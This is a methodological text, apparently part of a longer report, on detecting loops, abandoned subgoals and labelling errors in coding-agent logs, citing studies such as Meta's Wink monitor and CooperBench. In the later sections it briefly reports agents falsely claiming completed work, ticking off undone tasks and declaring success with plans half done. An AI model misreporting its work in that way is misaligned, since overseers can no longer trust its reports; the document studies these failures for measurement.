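According to Chen and colleagues, the detector in OpenHands flags an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. The illustration has only three in a row, so the detector would not flag it.

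The unit of counting matters as much as the rule. In the illustration, repeats make up 21 percent of the steps if the result has to match and 36 percent if it doesn't. If the analyst counts runs instead of steps, this run contains a loop under all four rules in the table.

### When repetition is useful

Rerunning a test after an edit is the most common useful repeat, and most plans for repairing software require it. Rules that compare results usually avoid counting it as a loop, since a successful edit changes the result.

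Rules for counting loops can still miss real repeats or count false ones. Test output often includes the running time, so two runs with the same error may differ by a few characters, and a rule that requires identical results will miss the repeat. When Chen and colleagues instead treated results as equal if they were at least 90 percent similar, the number of usable repeats in their training data rose from 9,403 to 10,265. Their benchmark returns short, tidy results, so the difference could be much larger in logs full of shell output.

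Polling causes the opposite error. An agent that has started a long build may check on it every minute and read "running" ten times. Nine of those checks match an earlier call and result, even though the agent is right to wait and each check confirms that the build is still going. To avoid counting these checks as loops, an analyst can list the commands that only check a status, or use timestamps to see whether the agent waited between checks. Retries after a dropped connection need similar treatment.

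Reading a file again may also be sensible if the harness has replaced the first reading with a summary. The log then contains the same text twice, but the agent had only the summary when it made the second call. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from other repeats for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, in a harness that summarised the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). The agent looped in 57.3 percent of runs. This total includes 25.2 percent of runs in which the agent repeated at least one call whose full text was still in its context, and 32.1 percent in which the harness had summarised every call that the agent repeated.

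They also took 300 points in these runs and asked the model for its next action with and without the record of the last completed call. It repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and in 48.8 percent without it. Many loops after compaction are therefore failures of memory and reveal little about how the agent plans. A limit of 4,096 tokens is very low for a coding agent, so the rates themselves probably don't apply to everyday tools.

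### How much the definition changes the results

These experiments used the CodeGym benchmark, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of function calls. With summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated an earlier call in 69.8 percent of tasks and got an identical result in 57.3 percent. Of all its steps, 24.9 percent repeated an earlier call and got the same result, while 10.6 percent repeated a call but got a new result. A detector that ignored results would therefore be wrong for 30 percent of the repeats it found.

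Chen and colleagues then trained the model to avoid loops. Exact repeats fell to 2.5 percent of steps and repeats with a new result to 5.8 percent, so about 70 percent of the steps the same detector flags would now be false alarms. Ignoring results becomes less acceptable as agents improve, because a larger share of their remaining repeats is useful.

The researchers also counted four other patterns in the untrained model's runs. The table gives percentages for runs with the full history and for runs with summaries. The odds ratio, calculated from the full-history runs, divides the odds of failure in tasks with the pattern by the odds in tasks without it. A ratio above 1 means failure was more common in tasks with the pattern.

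| Pattern | Tasks, full / summaries | Actions, full / summaries | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of call and result | 28.6 / 57.0 | 6.6 / 24.8 | 1.62 |
| Same tool, other arguments, with the same result or only a small change to the arguments | 75.7 / 77.9 | 46.7 / 34.3 | 0.68 |
| Arguments that alternate (A, B, A) within three calls | 3.3 / 3.4 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 3.10 |
| Different action, but a result already in the context | 52.3 / 56.3 | 21.1 / 22.5 | 0.69 |
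| Same call with a new result | 30.0 / 39.2 | 8.9 / 10.7 | 2.00 |

Between 3 and 76 percent of tasks with the full history contained repetition, depending on which pattern is counted. Similar calls with slightly different arguments were more common in tasks that the agent solved, so they mostly look like ordinary searching. Any definition that includes "similar" calls therefore risks counting ordinary searching as repetition, unless a judge also checks for progress.

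Chen and colleagues defined loops as exact repeats because summarising the history increased these far more than any other pattern. That is a good reason in a study of memory, but it does not show that exact repeats are the most harmful kind. Repeats with a new result, labelled "productive" in the study, were more strongly associated with failure than exact repeats were. This is probably because harder tasks need more checking, which could also explain part of the association between exact repeats and failure. Alternating arguments had the highest odds ratio but occurred in only about 3 percent of tasks.

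### Whether loops cause failure

Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models with summarised histories, 59.5 percent of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 percent of the others. The gap was especially wide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, which failed in 48 percent of its looping runs and 12 percent of its other runs.

Some of this gap comes from the length of the runs, as with the repetition that Bouzenia and Pradel found in failed runs. Loops also become more frequent as a run goes on. For Qwen3-8B with summaries, exact repeats made up 4.1 percent of steps 1 to 5 and 42.8 percent of steps 16 to 20. A fair comparison would therefore use the same stage of each run.

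The training experiment is better evidence because it changed how often the agent looped. Chen and colleagues paired each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later action. They didn't use information about whether the run had succeeded.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before / after | Tasks solved, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% / 6.1% | 25.1% / 25.9% |
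| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% / 12.3% | 45.1% / 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% / 12.9% | 37.7% / 44.8% |

For the smallest model, removing nearly all the loops made almost no difference to the success rate. Its loops seem to have been mainly a symptom of tasks that it could not solve anyway. The larger models' success rates rose by about 7 percentage points, which suggests that loops had been taking up steps that those models could have used better.

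The training also shortened Qwen3-8B's runs, from an average of 15.0 steps to 4.7. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model declared the task finished 24.0 percent of the time, up from 3.6 percent. An agent that gives up early has little chance to loop, so a loop rate means little without the length of the runs and the share of tasks solved. However, the trained model also repeated itself less at each stage of a run, so shorter runs do not explain all of the reduction in looping.

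The harness can also hide loops from an analyst who counts only executed calls. In another test, the harness blocked any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. Exact repeats then appeared among the executed calls in only 5.7 percent of tasks, but the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 percent. That was about as often as without the block, and the block did not increase the number of tasks solved.

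The way an environment presents its tools also affects how often agents repeat themselves. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Xu and colleagues found that agents repeated themselves less when they chose from a list of every available action than when they filled in templates such as "open [object]". In a science simulation with about 500 available actions, most models repeated themselves less with the templates. A change in the loop rate after a software update may therefore be due to the new tools rather than the agent's planning.

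### Loops in Meta's production logs

Nanda and colleagues looked for loops in the everyday work of Meta's developers, thousands of whom use a coding agent through an extension for the editor VS Code. They began with hundreds of logs that developers had marked with "Dislike" and found three kinds of trouble:

- The agent departed from the request, either by not following instructions or by making changes that nobody had asked for.
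- It had reasoning problems, a category in which the study defines only one type, the loop.
- It kept making faulty tool calls without correcting them, or ignored the fact that they had failed.

For each problem, the researchers set up a classifier, a language model that reads the log up to a given step and answers yes or no. They compared several models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. They required a precision of at least 80 percent, meaning that at least four in five flagged logs had to have the problem.

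They then applied the classifiers to a random sample from five consecutive weeks. The text gives the sample size as 42,920 logs, but the results table gives 42,807, and only the smaller number fits the percentages. The next table shows results for the whole sample and, separately, for two models from late 2025.

| Percentage of logs | Whole sample | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 5.21 | 2.18 | 3.59 |
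| Did not follow instructions | 15.95 | 18.69 | 13.19 |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.62 | 6.55 | 5.20 |
| Tool-call failures | 14.02 | 10.99 | 11.08 |
| At least one of these | 29.2 | not given | not given |

Loops were the rarest of the four problems, appearing in 2,232 logs. The rate is far below the 57 percent on CodeGym, but Meta's classifier looks for a lack of progress, while Chen and colleagues count a single repeated call as a loop. The models, tasks and memory limits also differ.

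Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but looped about 65 percent more often. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in tool-call failures was not. These results support Nanda and colleagues' conclusion that newer models do not remove every problem. They don't show that Opus 4.5 would loop more often on the same tasks, because developers may have given it harder tasks or left it to work for longer.

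### What Meta's interventions achieved

Wink, the system the study is named after, tries to stop these problems while the agent is working. At fixed intervals, a second model reads the log without delaying the agent. If it finds a problem, it writes short instructions on what to do and what to avoid, and the harness adds them to the conversation as a reminder that the user can't see. For example, the second model tells an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the copy it already has.

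Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 logs in which Wink had intervened. An LLM judge read each log up to the intervention, then the instructions and the next 15 steps. It counted the agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. The last column of the table combines the two groups.

| Problem | One intervention: logs, share recovered | Several interventions: logs, share recovered | All, share recovered |
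|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 963, 94.3% | 2,414, 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Tool-call failures | 2,604, 91.6% | 1,531, 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Departures from the request | 1,627, 87.8% | 1,415, 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Total | 5,194, 90.9% | 5,360, 79.1% | 84.9% |

The abstract emphasises the 90 percent recovery rate after a single intervention. This figure is partly circular, because an agent that kept misbehaving would often have received a second intervention and been counted in the group with several. Reasoning problems have the best recovery rate after one intervention but the worst overall, since agents needed several interventions in 71 percent of these logs. Loops therefore seem to be the hardest of the three problems to stop.

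These rates don't show how many agents would have recovered without help, because all the logs come from sessions in which Wink was active. Nanda and colleagues note that Wink's advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered. The judge also made mistakes, and its precision was 86 percent in a manual check of dozens of logs.

The researchers read a sample of the failures and found that the agent had ignored the advice in 37 percent and stopped too early in 22 percent. The rest involved faults in the editor or tools, difficult merge conflicts, or an agent that misjudged its own state.

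A separate test compared logs where Wink only looked for problems with logs where it also intervened. It found a problem in 18.61 percent of 3,864 checks without intervention and in 15.14 percent of 4,168 checks with it. The reported p-value is 0.00003, but the real uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the checks came from only 711 and 759 logs, respectively, and checks of the same log are not independent.

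The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Meta split its live traffic into two halves for 15 days and switched Wink on for one of them:

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Working time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

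These are relative changes, and the last could easily be due to chance. They are much smaller than a 90 percent recovery rate would suggest, even considering that most sessions had no problem to correct. Wink probably helps a little, but many of the recoveries would have happened anyway or made little difference to the session. The experiment's published results don't include the loop rate or any measure of whether the code was better.

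### How a subgoal can end

A loop leaves a visible pattern in the log, whereas an abandoned subgoal shows up as something missing. To count these, an analyst first has to list the subgoals that the agent declared or began, and then decide how each one ended. The changelog entry in the illustration shows the possibilities:

| End | Meaning | How it would look for the changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent did the work | It adds an entry before submitting |
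| Replaced | The agent or the user explicitly put something else in its place, or dropped it for a stated reason | The agent writes that the project generates its changelog automatically |
| Deferred | The agent explicitly left it for later or handed it back to the user | The final message says that the changelog still needs an entry |
| Abandoned | The agent finished without doing the work or mentioning it | It submits at step 14, as in the illustration |
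| Unknown | The log stops while the agent could still have done the work | The user interrupts the agent after step 12 |

A step labelled "abandoned" may be one the agent forgot or one it decided against without saying so. The two cases look the same in a log, but only forgetting is a failure to keep track of the plan.

The analyst should assign these labels at the end of the log, because a subgoal's status can change. For example, an agent may write that it will update the changelog once the tests pass but never return to it, so a subgoal that was first deferred is abandoned by the end.

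The period over which subgoals are counted also has to be clear. In a deployed log, an agent may leave a subgoal open at the end of one turn and complete it in the next, after the user has replied. Counting by turn would record that subgoal as abandoned, while counting by session would record it as completed.

### Looking for unfinished work

To-do lists are the easiest place to start. If the agent says it has finished but the last version of its list still has open items, it may have abandoned them. It may instead have done the work without updating the list, so the analyst should look for matching actions in the log. Checking the completed items is just as important, because an agent can tick off a task it never did.

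Some harnesses also intervene when an agent leaves items unfinished. When an agent in OpenDev tries to finish with open items, the harness lists them in a message and tells the agent to continue. It sends at most two of these reminders, then lets the agent finish. The developers added them because, in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls, agents consistently lost track of their initial instructions and sometimes declared success with half the list undone. This evidence comes from engineering experience, not a controlled measurement, but it fits the idea that long logs contain more forgotten work.

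An agent that leaves an item open after two reminders has probably not just forgotten it, though forgetting is a more likely explanation in a harness without reminders. Reminders should also reduce the number of open items, so a product with fewer of them does not necessarily have a model that keeps better track of its plans.

**Declared steps without a matching action** are useful where the plan is in prose. A program like the declared-step checker used by Oota and colleagues can find them, but such a step isn't necessarily an abandoned subgoal. The agent may have done the work in a way the program didn't recognise, or the step may have proved unnecessary. In their experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash often solved a task without completing its declared steps.

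**Unfinished edits** can reveal subgoals that the agent never declared. For instance, the agent may rename a function in one file but leave the old name in others, create a function that contains only a placeholder, or never retry an edit that failed. The analyst has to compare these edits with the final state of the code, because the agent may have solved the problem in a way that made the change unnecessary.

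Opening a file is not enough evidence that the agent has a subgoal. At step 7 of the illustration, the agent opens timezone.py for an unknown reason and never returns to it. Counting every such detour would make careful exploration look like a series of abandoned plans.

A subagent may have completed a subgoal that has no matching action in the main log, so the analyst should treat the subgoal's status as unknown if the subagent's transcript is missing.

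### Logs that stop early

An open subgoal counts as abandoned only if the agent had the opportunity to finish it and chose to stop. The way the run ended is therefore part of the evidence. In OpenDev, a run can end in several ways:

- The agent calls a completion tool or sends a final message without a tool call. It chose to stop, so open items that it doesn't mention are abandoned.
- It reaches the limit on the number of steps. The harness stopped it, so the end of any open item is unknown.
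- It uses up its attempts to recover from an error. The blocked item has failed, and later items that depended on it never had a chance.
- The user interrupts it. Open items are unknown unless the user's next message cancels or replaces them.

In deployed logs such as those in SWE-chat, interruptions are common enough to affect the results. A user may interrupt because the agent is going wrong, they have thought of a better approach, or they have seen enough to finish the work themselves. Only the first reason reflects badly on the agent, and even then the agent might have corrected itself without the interruption.

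A log can also stop because the user closed the program, the connection failed or data collection ended. If the user resumes the session the next day, the missing work may appear in another file. Anthropic's measure of abandoned sessions, discussed in the previous section, cannot replace a count of abandoned subgoals, because the user may have given up rather than the agent.

Suppose that 100 declared subgoals end as follows: 70 completed, 5 replaced, 5 deferred, 8 abandoned and 12 unknown. (These numbers are invented.) If N is the number of subgoals, A the number abandoned and U the number unknown, the true share of abandoned subgoals lies between

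A/N = 8/100 = 8 percent and (A + U)/N = 20/100 = 20 percent.

Counting every unfinished subgoal in a cut-off log as abandoned gives the upper limit, which is two and a half times the lower one. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 8/88, or 9.1 percent, which is a fair estimate only if the interrupted subgoals would have ended like the others. Users probably interrupt more often when the work is going badly, and long runs are more likely to reach a limit, so the real share may well be higher. Unless the analyst can find out how the interrupted work ended, it is safer to report the whole range.

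## How reliable the labels are

The counts in the previous sections depend on people, programs or LLM judges giving each step the right label. Researchers usually check the labels by having two or more annotators label the same steps and measuring how often they agree.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps to which both annotators gave the same label. It makes rare labels look much more reliable than they are. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 steps and mark those that show replanning. Each marks 20 steps, 10 of which the other also marks. They agree on these 10 steps and on 970 that neither marks, so raw agreement is 98 percent. Yet each annotator disagrees with half of the other's marks. An annotator who marked nothing would also agree with either of them on 98 percent of steps.

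Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would result if each annotator used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

In the example, pₑ = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49.

The annotator who marked nothing would get a kappa of 0. If both annotators had marked half of the steps and still agreed on 98 percent, kappa would be 0.96. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the label is. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models labelling the same logs agreed 91 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. The raw agreement is lower than in the replanning example, but kappa is much higher because the models would have agreed only about 50 percent of the time by chance.

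Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by averaging the agreement of all pairs. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and can count small differences between labels as less serious than large ones.

None of these statistics shows that the labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistake. They can also correctly apply a rule that doesn't capture what it was meant to. For example, an annotator following the phase rules would label step 9 of the illustration Validation.

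### Phases, planning and loops

Phase labels have the highest published agreement. In *From Plan to Action* (Liu et al.), two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing the labels their program had assigned. Fleiss' kappa across the two researchers and the program was 0.99.

But these were unusually easy actions. The researchers drew 20 runs for each of four models and took the first action in each of the four phases. In the illustration, this would select steps 1, 3, 8 and 9, but not step 7, where the agent opened a file for no clear reason, or step 10, the installation. The sample also contains no actions labelled General, so it can't reveal phases that the program overlooked. Four models with 20 runs each give 320 actions only if every run went through all four phases, which three of the models often failed to do, so the sample apparently excludes the runs that departed most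 from the plan. The result shows that the rules work on clear cases, but agreement on an average step could be much lower.

Planning is much harder to label. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and the open model GPT-OSS-120B labelled the same 56 steps from eight runs. The person found planning in 11 steps (20 percent) and the model found it in 22 (39 percent), with a kappa of 0.22. These numbers imply that they agreed on only seven planning steps. For reasoning, kappa was 0.14. The sample is small, but a study that relied on this model would have reported planning in twice as many steps as the person did.

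Finer categories also reduce agreement. Gao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply the Act·ONOMY codebook separately. Agreement was high for the 10 broad actions, which include planning, and lower for the more detailed categories. The calculation covers only passages that the annotators' selections had in common, so it excludes disagreements about whether a passage should be labelled.

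For loops, published agreement ranges from good to poor. *LocalLSTC* (2026) had two people label problems in 185 runs of agents that operate graphical interfaces. Of its seven labels, loops had the highest kappa, 0.79. In contrast, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, obtained only 0.37 for "repeated or stalled progress". They studied 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, mostly on websites. Three annotators labelled every run independently:

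| What they labelled | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Main failure category | 0.62 | 85.6% |
| Violation of a task constraint | 0.70 | 90.9% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.37 | 68.8% |
| Unresolved problem at runtime | 0.72 | 79.3% |
| Plan, action and outcome inconsistent | 0.69 | 82.7% |
| Type of event where the failure began | 0.81 | 91.0% |
| Exact event where the failure began | not defined | 73.9% |

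The low figure for repetition probably comes from the codebook. Luan and colleagues count repetition only if the log already shows that the current plan cannot succeed. A single justified retry or a retry with new parameters does not count. Annotators may see the same repeated calls but disagree about when the plan could no longer succeed. A rule that only compares calls and results avoids this judgement, but it also counts harmless repeats.

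The 0.62 for the main category needs caution because it or another published number may be wrong. If the 0.62 and the average pairwise agreement of 90 percent are both correct, the first three annotators put about 85 percent of their labels in one category. But in the final annotation, which a fourth annotator produced, the largest category has only 38 percent. The fourth annotator's changes cannot explain the whole gap, because the final annotation fully matched at least one of the first three in 436 of the 536 cases.

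### Why locating a step is harder

Some studies ask annotators to find the decisive step in a failed run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three people did this for 220 failed runs of two multi-agent systems and SWE-agent. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on the agent or component responsible and 0.64 on the decisive step. These values can't be compared directly with the kappas above because the statistics, the logs and the number of possible answers differ.

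Agreement is likely to be lower on a step than on a phase. A phase is one of a few labels, and the command usually makes the choice obvious. An annotator locating a change of plan or the start of a failure has to choose among all the steps in the log. Two people who agree about what happened may choose neighbouring steps, and an exact comparison counts this as complete disagreement. In the illustration, the response to the package error could begin at step 7 or step 10, depending on why the agent opened timezone.py. Some studies therefore also report how often a judge comes within a few steps of the reference label.

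Definitions of the decisive step also differ. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and they consider a failure still avoidable if a later agent has the job of catching the mistake. Suppose a search agent invents a fact at step 4 and a verifier approves it at step 6. The decisive step is step 4 under the first definition and step 6 under the second, so two annotators using different definitions would disagree even if both were careful.

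Both definitions concern what would have happened in a run nobody observed. Luan and colleagues restored the recorded history of each failed run up to the event where the failure began, then let the system continue. The same failure recurred in 81 percent of attempts. The other attempts went differently, though they may also have failed. Because a run can continue differently from the same history by chance, an annotator can only estimate whether a step made failure inevitable.

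### Agreement after discussion

Many datasets contain labels that the annotators settled by discussion. Zhang and colleagues divided 184 failure logs among three experts, who spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Chen and colleagues used a similar procedure and report that the final labels were unanimous.

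Unanimity after a discussion does not show that another group would have reached the same labels, because the annotators have heard each other's arguments and one confident person may have convinced the others. Discussion can still improve the labels by bringing up evidence that somebody missed, so it makes sense to use the labels from after the discussion but measure agreement before it.

The alphas of 0.72 and 0.64 come from the first, independent round. However, Chen and colleagues distributed the logs evenly among the annotators and do not say how many logs more than one person labelled. After the first round, Luan and colleagues had a fourth annotator read each log and its three earlier annotations before deciding on the final annotation. The three had agreed on every part of the annotation in 210 cases, and the fourth changed 23 of these. In 100 of the 536 cases, the final annotation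 matched none of the original three. This may mean that the fourth annotator corrected many mistakes, or that a different fourth annotator would have produced a noticeably different dataset.

A shared draft can also raise agreement between annotators. In their study of recovery from errors, Zhao and colleagues report kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for the key labels. Two people annotated every failed run, but both started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. If the draft contained a plausible mistake, both may have accepted it. The final labels may well be good, since the annotators checked the evidence in the complete log, but these kappas are not comparable with those from annotators who started with a blank form.

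### Checking LLM judges against people

Researchers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a small sample. For each labelling task in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues had two researchers refine the codebook on 10 examples and then independently label 90 more. The two then resolved their disagreements, which gave 100 reference labels for testing the judges.

The two researchers agreed on user pushback with a kappa of 0.83 across four categories: correction, rejection, failure report and no pushback. The judges did considerably worse. GPT-5.4 matched the reference label in 74 percent of cases. Baumann and colleagues chose the much cheaper Qwen 3.5 9B, which matched in 67 percent, or 79 percent when judging only whether the user pushed back at all.

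Labelling errors make the finding that users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns uncertain. If the judge is wrong about 21 percent of messages and all its errors go in the same direction, the true figure could be from about 25 to 67 percent. Errors in opposite directions probably cancel to some extent, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy alone. The finding that users changed their goal in 4.6 or 8.0 percent of sessions is even less certain. It comes from a judge with 69 percent accuracy across four types of user, and in such a small group, wrong labels could easily outnumber the real cases. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

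Their accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. They tested 9 to 11 models for each task, with several versions of the instructions, and used the same 100 labels both to choose the best version and to report its accuracy. Some of the chosen versions will have scored well on those 100 examples partly by chance.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. In this benchmark, pairs of coding agents build related features in the same project. GPT-5 labelled the symptoms of each failure, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question. Human experts labelled 50 randomly chosen runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48 of them (96 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86 to 99 percent).

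However, 96 percent is raw agreement, and the codebook has ten symptoms of failure. A symptom that occurs in 4 percent of failed runs would appear in about two of the 50. The judge could miss both and still agree with the experts on the other 48. A test of this size supports the common labels but provides very little evidence about the rare ones, which are likely to include replanning in a study of planning.

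In *LocalLSTC*, two annotators labelled the same logs and agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on whether a run contained any of the listed problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had kappas of 0.63 and 0.64 with them. The model was somewhat less reliable than a second person, but much of its disagreement with either annotator may come from cases that are unclear to everyone.

Some researchers compare the labels from several models and ask people to decide only when the models disagree. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 choose the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three models agreed in 766 cases, and two of the three agreed in another 346. People decided the remaining 384. This saves a lot of work, but the models may all make the same mistake about a log, and nobody checks those cases.

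Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because a model can repeat its own errors. *TraceML* (2026), a study of how people and agents develop machine-learning systems, uses models to label the intent behind each change. Repeated runs of one model agreed with a kappa of 0.83, but two different models agreed with a kappa of only 0.61. Part of this gap comes from answers that the software could not read, which count as disagreements. Without them, the kappa between the two models is 0.72.

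### Hindsight and the agent's own account

A judge that reads the whole log may, like a person, be influenced by the outcome when it labels the earlier steps. *CodeTracer* (2026) deliberately uses hindsight in its codebook. For a failed run, the annotator works backwards from the failing test, tracing the error step by step to the decision that led to it. The annotator also has the reference solution. This is a sensible way to find the cause of a failure, but a poor way to decide whether the agent planned well with the information it had at the time.

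Step 7 of the illustration, where the agent opened timezone.py, shows the problem. The step looks like an aimless detour because the bug was elsewhere, but the same action, taken with the same information, would look like good judgement if the bug had been in that file.

Knowing the outcome helps with some questions. Chen and colleagues tested judges with and without the correct answer to the task. The best judge that worked only from the log found the step annotators had marked as decisive in 30.3 percent of cases with the answer and 26.1 percent without it. For the responsible component, the figures were 65.9 and 59.1 percent. But the judges' task was to explain a failure, so these results don't measure how much the answer would bias a judge that labels planning. To reduce the risk of such bias, researchers can hide later steps and the final result. The classifiers that Nanda and colleagues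 used at Meta read the log only up to a given step, and Luan and colleagues remove reference answers and test verdicts before their judge confirms a possible problem.

A judge may also accept whatever the agent writes about its own work as true. Khatua and colleagues describe an agent that promised its partner to add a check at particular lines and later reported, with a checkmark, that it had, but the code was missing after the merge. A judge that read only the messages would have recorded the step as completed, so their judge also receives the changes each agent made, the merge reports and the test results.

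A judge can use the final code to catch an agent's false claims, but the code can also reveal how the run ended, which could bias the judge's reading of earlier steps. One solution is to label the log twice. In the first pass, the judge gets only the log up to the step in question, including the tool results, and labels what the agent was trying to do. In the second, it gets the final code and checks which declared steps the agent completed.

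### Correcting an observed rate

Once researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its counts. Besides the judge's precision, they need its recall, the share of logs with the problem that it flags. Let F be the number of flagged logs, T the number that really have the problem, and C the number of correctly flagged logs. Then precision = C/F and recall = C/T, which means that

C = F × precision = T × recall.

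Solving for T and dividing by the total number of logs gives

true rate = observed rate × precision ÷ recall.

In Meta's production logs, the classifier of Nanda and colleagues detected loops in 5.21 percent of the sample. They required a precision of at least 0.80. If the precision was exactly 0.80 and the recall was 0.60, which is only an assumption, the true rate would be

5.21 percent × 0.80 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.9 percent.

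The result would be 4.6 percent with a recall of 0.90 and 10.4 percent with a recall of 0.40. If precision and recall are equal, false alarms and missed cases cancel out and the observed rate is correct. High precision alone therefore does not make a rate accurate. Nanda and colleagues had good reason to emphasise precision because they used the labels to decide when to interrupt an agent, but estimating how common loops are depends just as much on recall.

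Precision also depends on how common the problem is, so it may not carry over from one group of logs to another. Under the assumptions above, the classifier wrongly flags about 1.1 percent of the logs without a loop. If this false-alarm rate, f, and the recall are the same for every model, then

observed rate = recall × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

which gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (recall − f).

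The observed loop rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were 2.18 and 3.59 percent. The correction changes them to about 1.8 and 4.2 percent. This raises the ratio of Opus 4.5's rate to Sonnet 4.5's from 1.65 to 2.3, because false alarms made up a larger share of Sonnet 4.5's observed rate.

Different assumptions could almost remove the difference. Suppose that precision was 0.80 for both models but the classifier found 60 percent of Opus 4.5's loops and only 40 percent of Sonnet 4.5's, perhaps because Sonnet 4.5's were less obvious. The true rates would then be 4.8 and 4.4 percent. The published p-value for this comparison accounts for chance variation in the sample of logs, but not for this kind of labelling error.

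### A validation procedure

At least two people should label the same steps independently, without seeing each other's labels, the judge's labels or the final outcome. They can first practise on a few logs and agree on rules for borderline cases, but those logs should not count towards the results. The researchers then calculate agreement for each label separately and publish the underlying counts before the annotators discuss their disagreements.

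The sample must include doubtful steps, such as those where a rule and the LLM judge disagree, or where the judge changes its answer when asked again. It also needs steps that the judge did not flag, since otherwise there is no way to measure recall. A purely random sample contains too few examples of a rare label, so it is better to draw separately from several groups and scale up the results. In the following invented example, a judge has flagged 200 of 10,000 steps as replanning, and people check 100 steps from each group:

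| Group | Steps in group | Replanning among 100 checked | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 200 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, doubtful | 800 | 10 | 80 |
| Not flagged, all others | 9,000 | 1 | 90 |
| All steps | 10,000 | | 330 |

The judge's precision is 80/100, or 0.80, and its recall is 160/330, or about 0.48. Correcting for both raises the estimated rate of replanning from the judge's 2 percent to 3.3 percent. Of the 300 checked steps, 91 (30 percent) showed replanning, so treating them as a random sample would have greatly overstated the rate.

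The estimate still depends heavily on the single case in the last group, which represents 90 steps. Recall would have been 0.67 if the people had found no cases there, and 0.38 if they had found two. Most of any extra checking should go to this group, even though reading so many ordinary steps is tedious. If the researchers also use the checked steps to improve the judge's instructions, they need a fresh sample to measure the judge's errors.

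Finally, researchers should report precision and recall for each label and each harness. An overall average can hide that a judge labels tests almost perfectly but replanning badly, or that it works well on one log format but misses half the cases in another. *TraceML* is a partial example, since it reports its human audit separately for changes made by people and by agents. Agreement was 80 percent for people's changes and no lower for agents' changes, which makes it less likely that bad labels caused the differences between the two groups. Without such a check, an analyst may mistake a difference in the judge's recall for a difference in how two agents plan.

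## Whether the same pattern means the same thing in different agents

Even when the labels are correct, a pattern that is associated with failure in one agent may be associated with success in another. The model, the harness and the difficulty of the task can all change what a pattern means, and most studies vary at least two of them at once.

### One effect for each harness and model

In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 64,380 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from 126 combinations of a model with one of 43 harnesses ("frameworks" in the paper).

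The researchers first grouped the combinations by 16 features of their logs, such as median length, error rate and how early each combination explores the code. They reduced these features to three dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to form five groups. A turn in the table is normally one call to the model.

| Group | Combinations | Median turns | Exploration that falls in the first quarter | Issues solved |
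|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| Compact, exploring first | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

The agents with the longest logs solved the same share of issues as those with the shortest. A harness can also appear in several groups. Mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness, produces short logs with weak models and long ones with strong models. The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. A standard measure of separation was slightly better with four, but Ma and colleagues chose five to keep agents that search before editing apart from agents that alternate edits and tests.

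The main analysis doesn't use these groups. For each combination, the researchers compared solved with unsolved runs using the rank-biserial correlation,

r = 1 − 2U/(n₁n₂),

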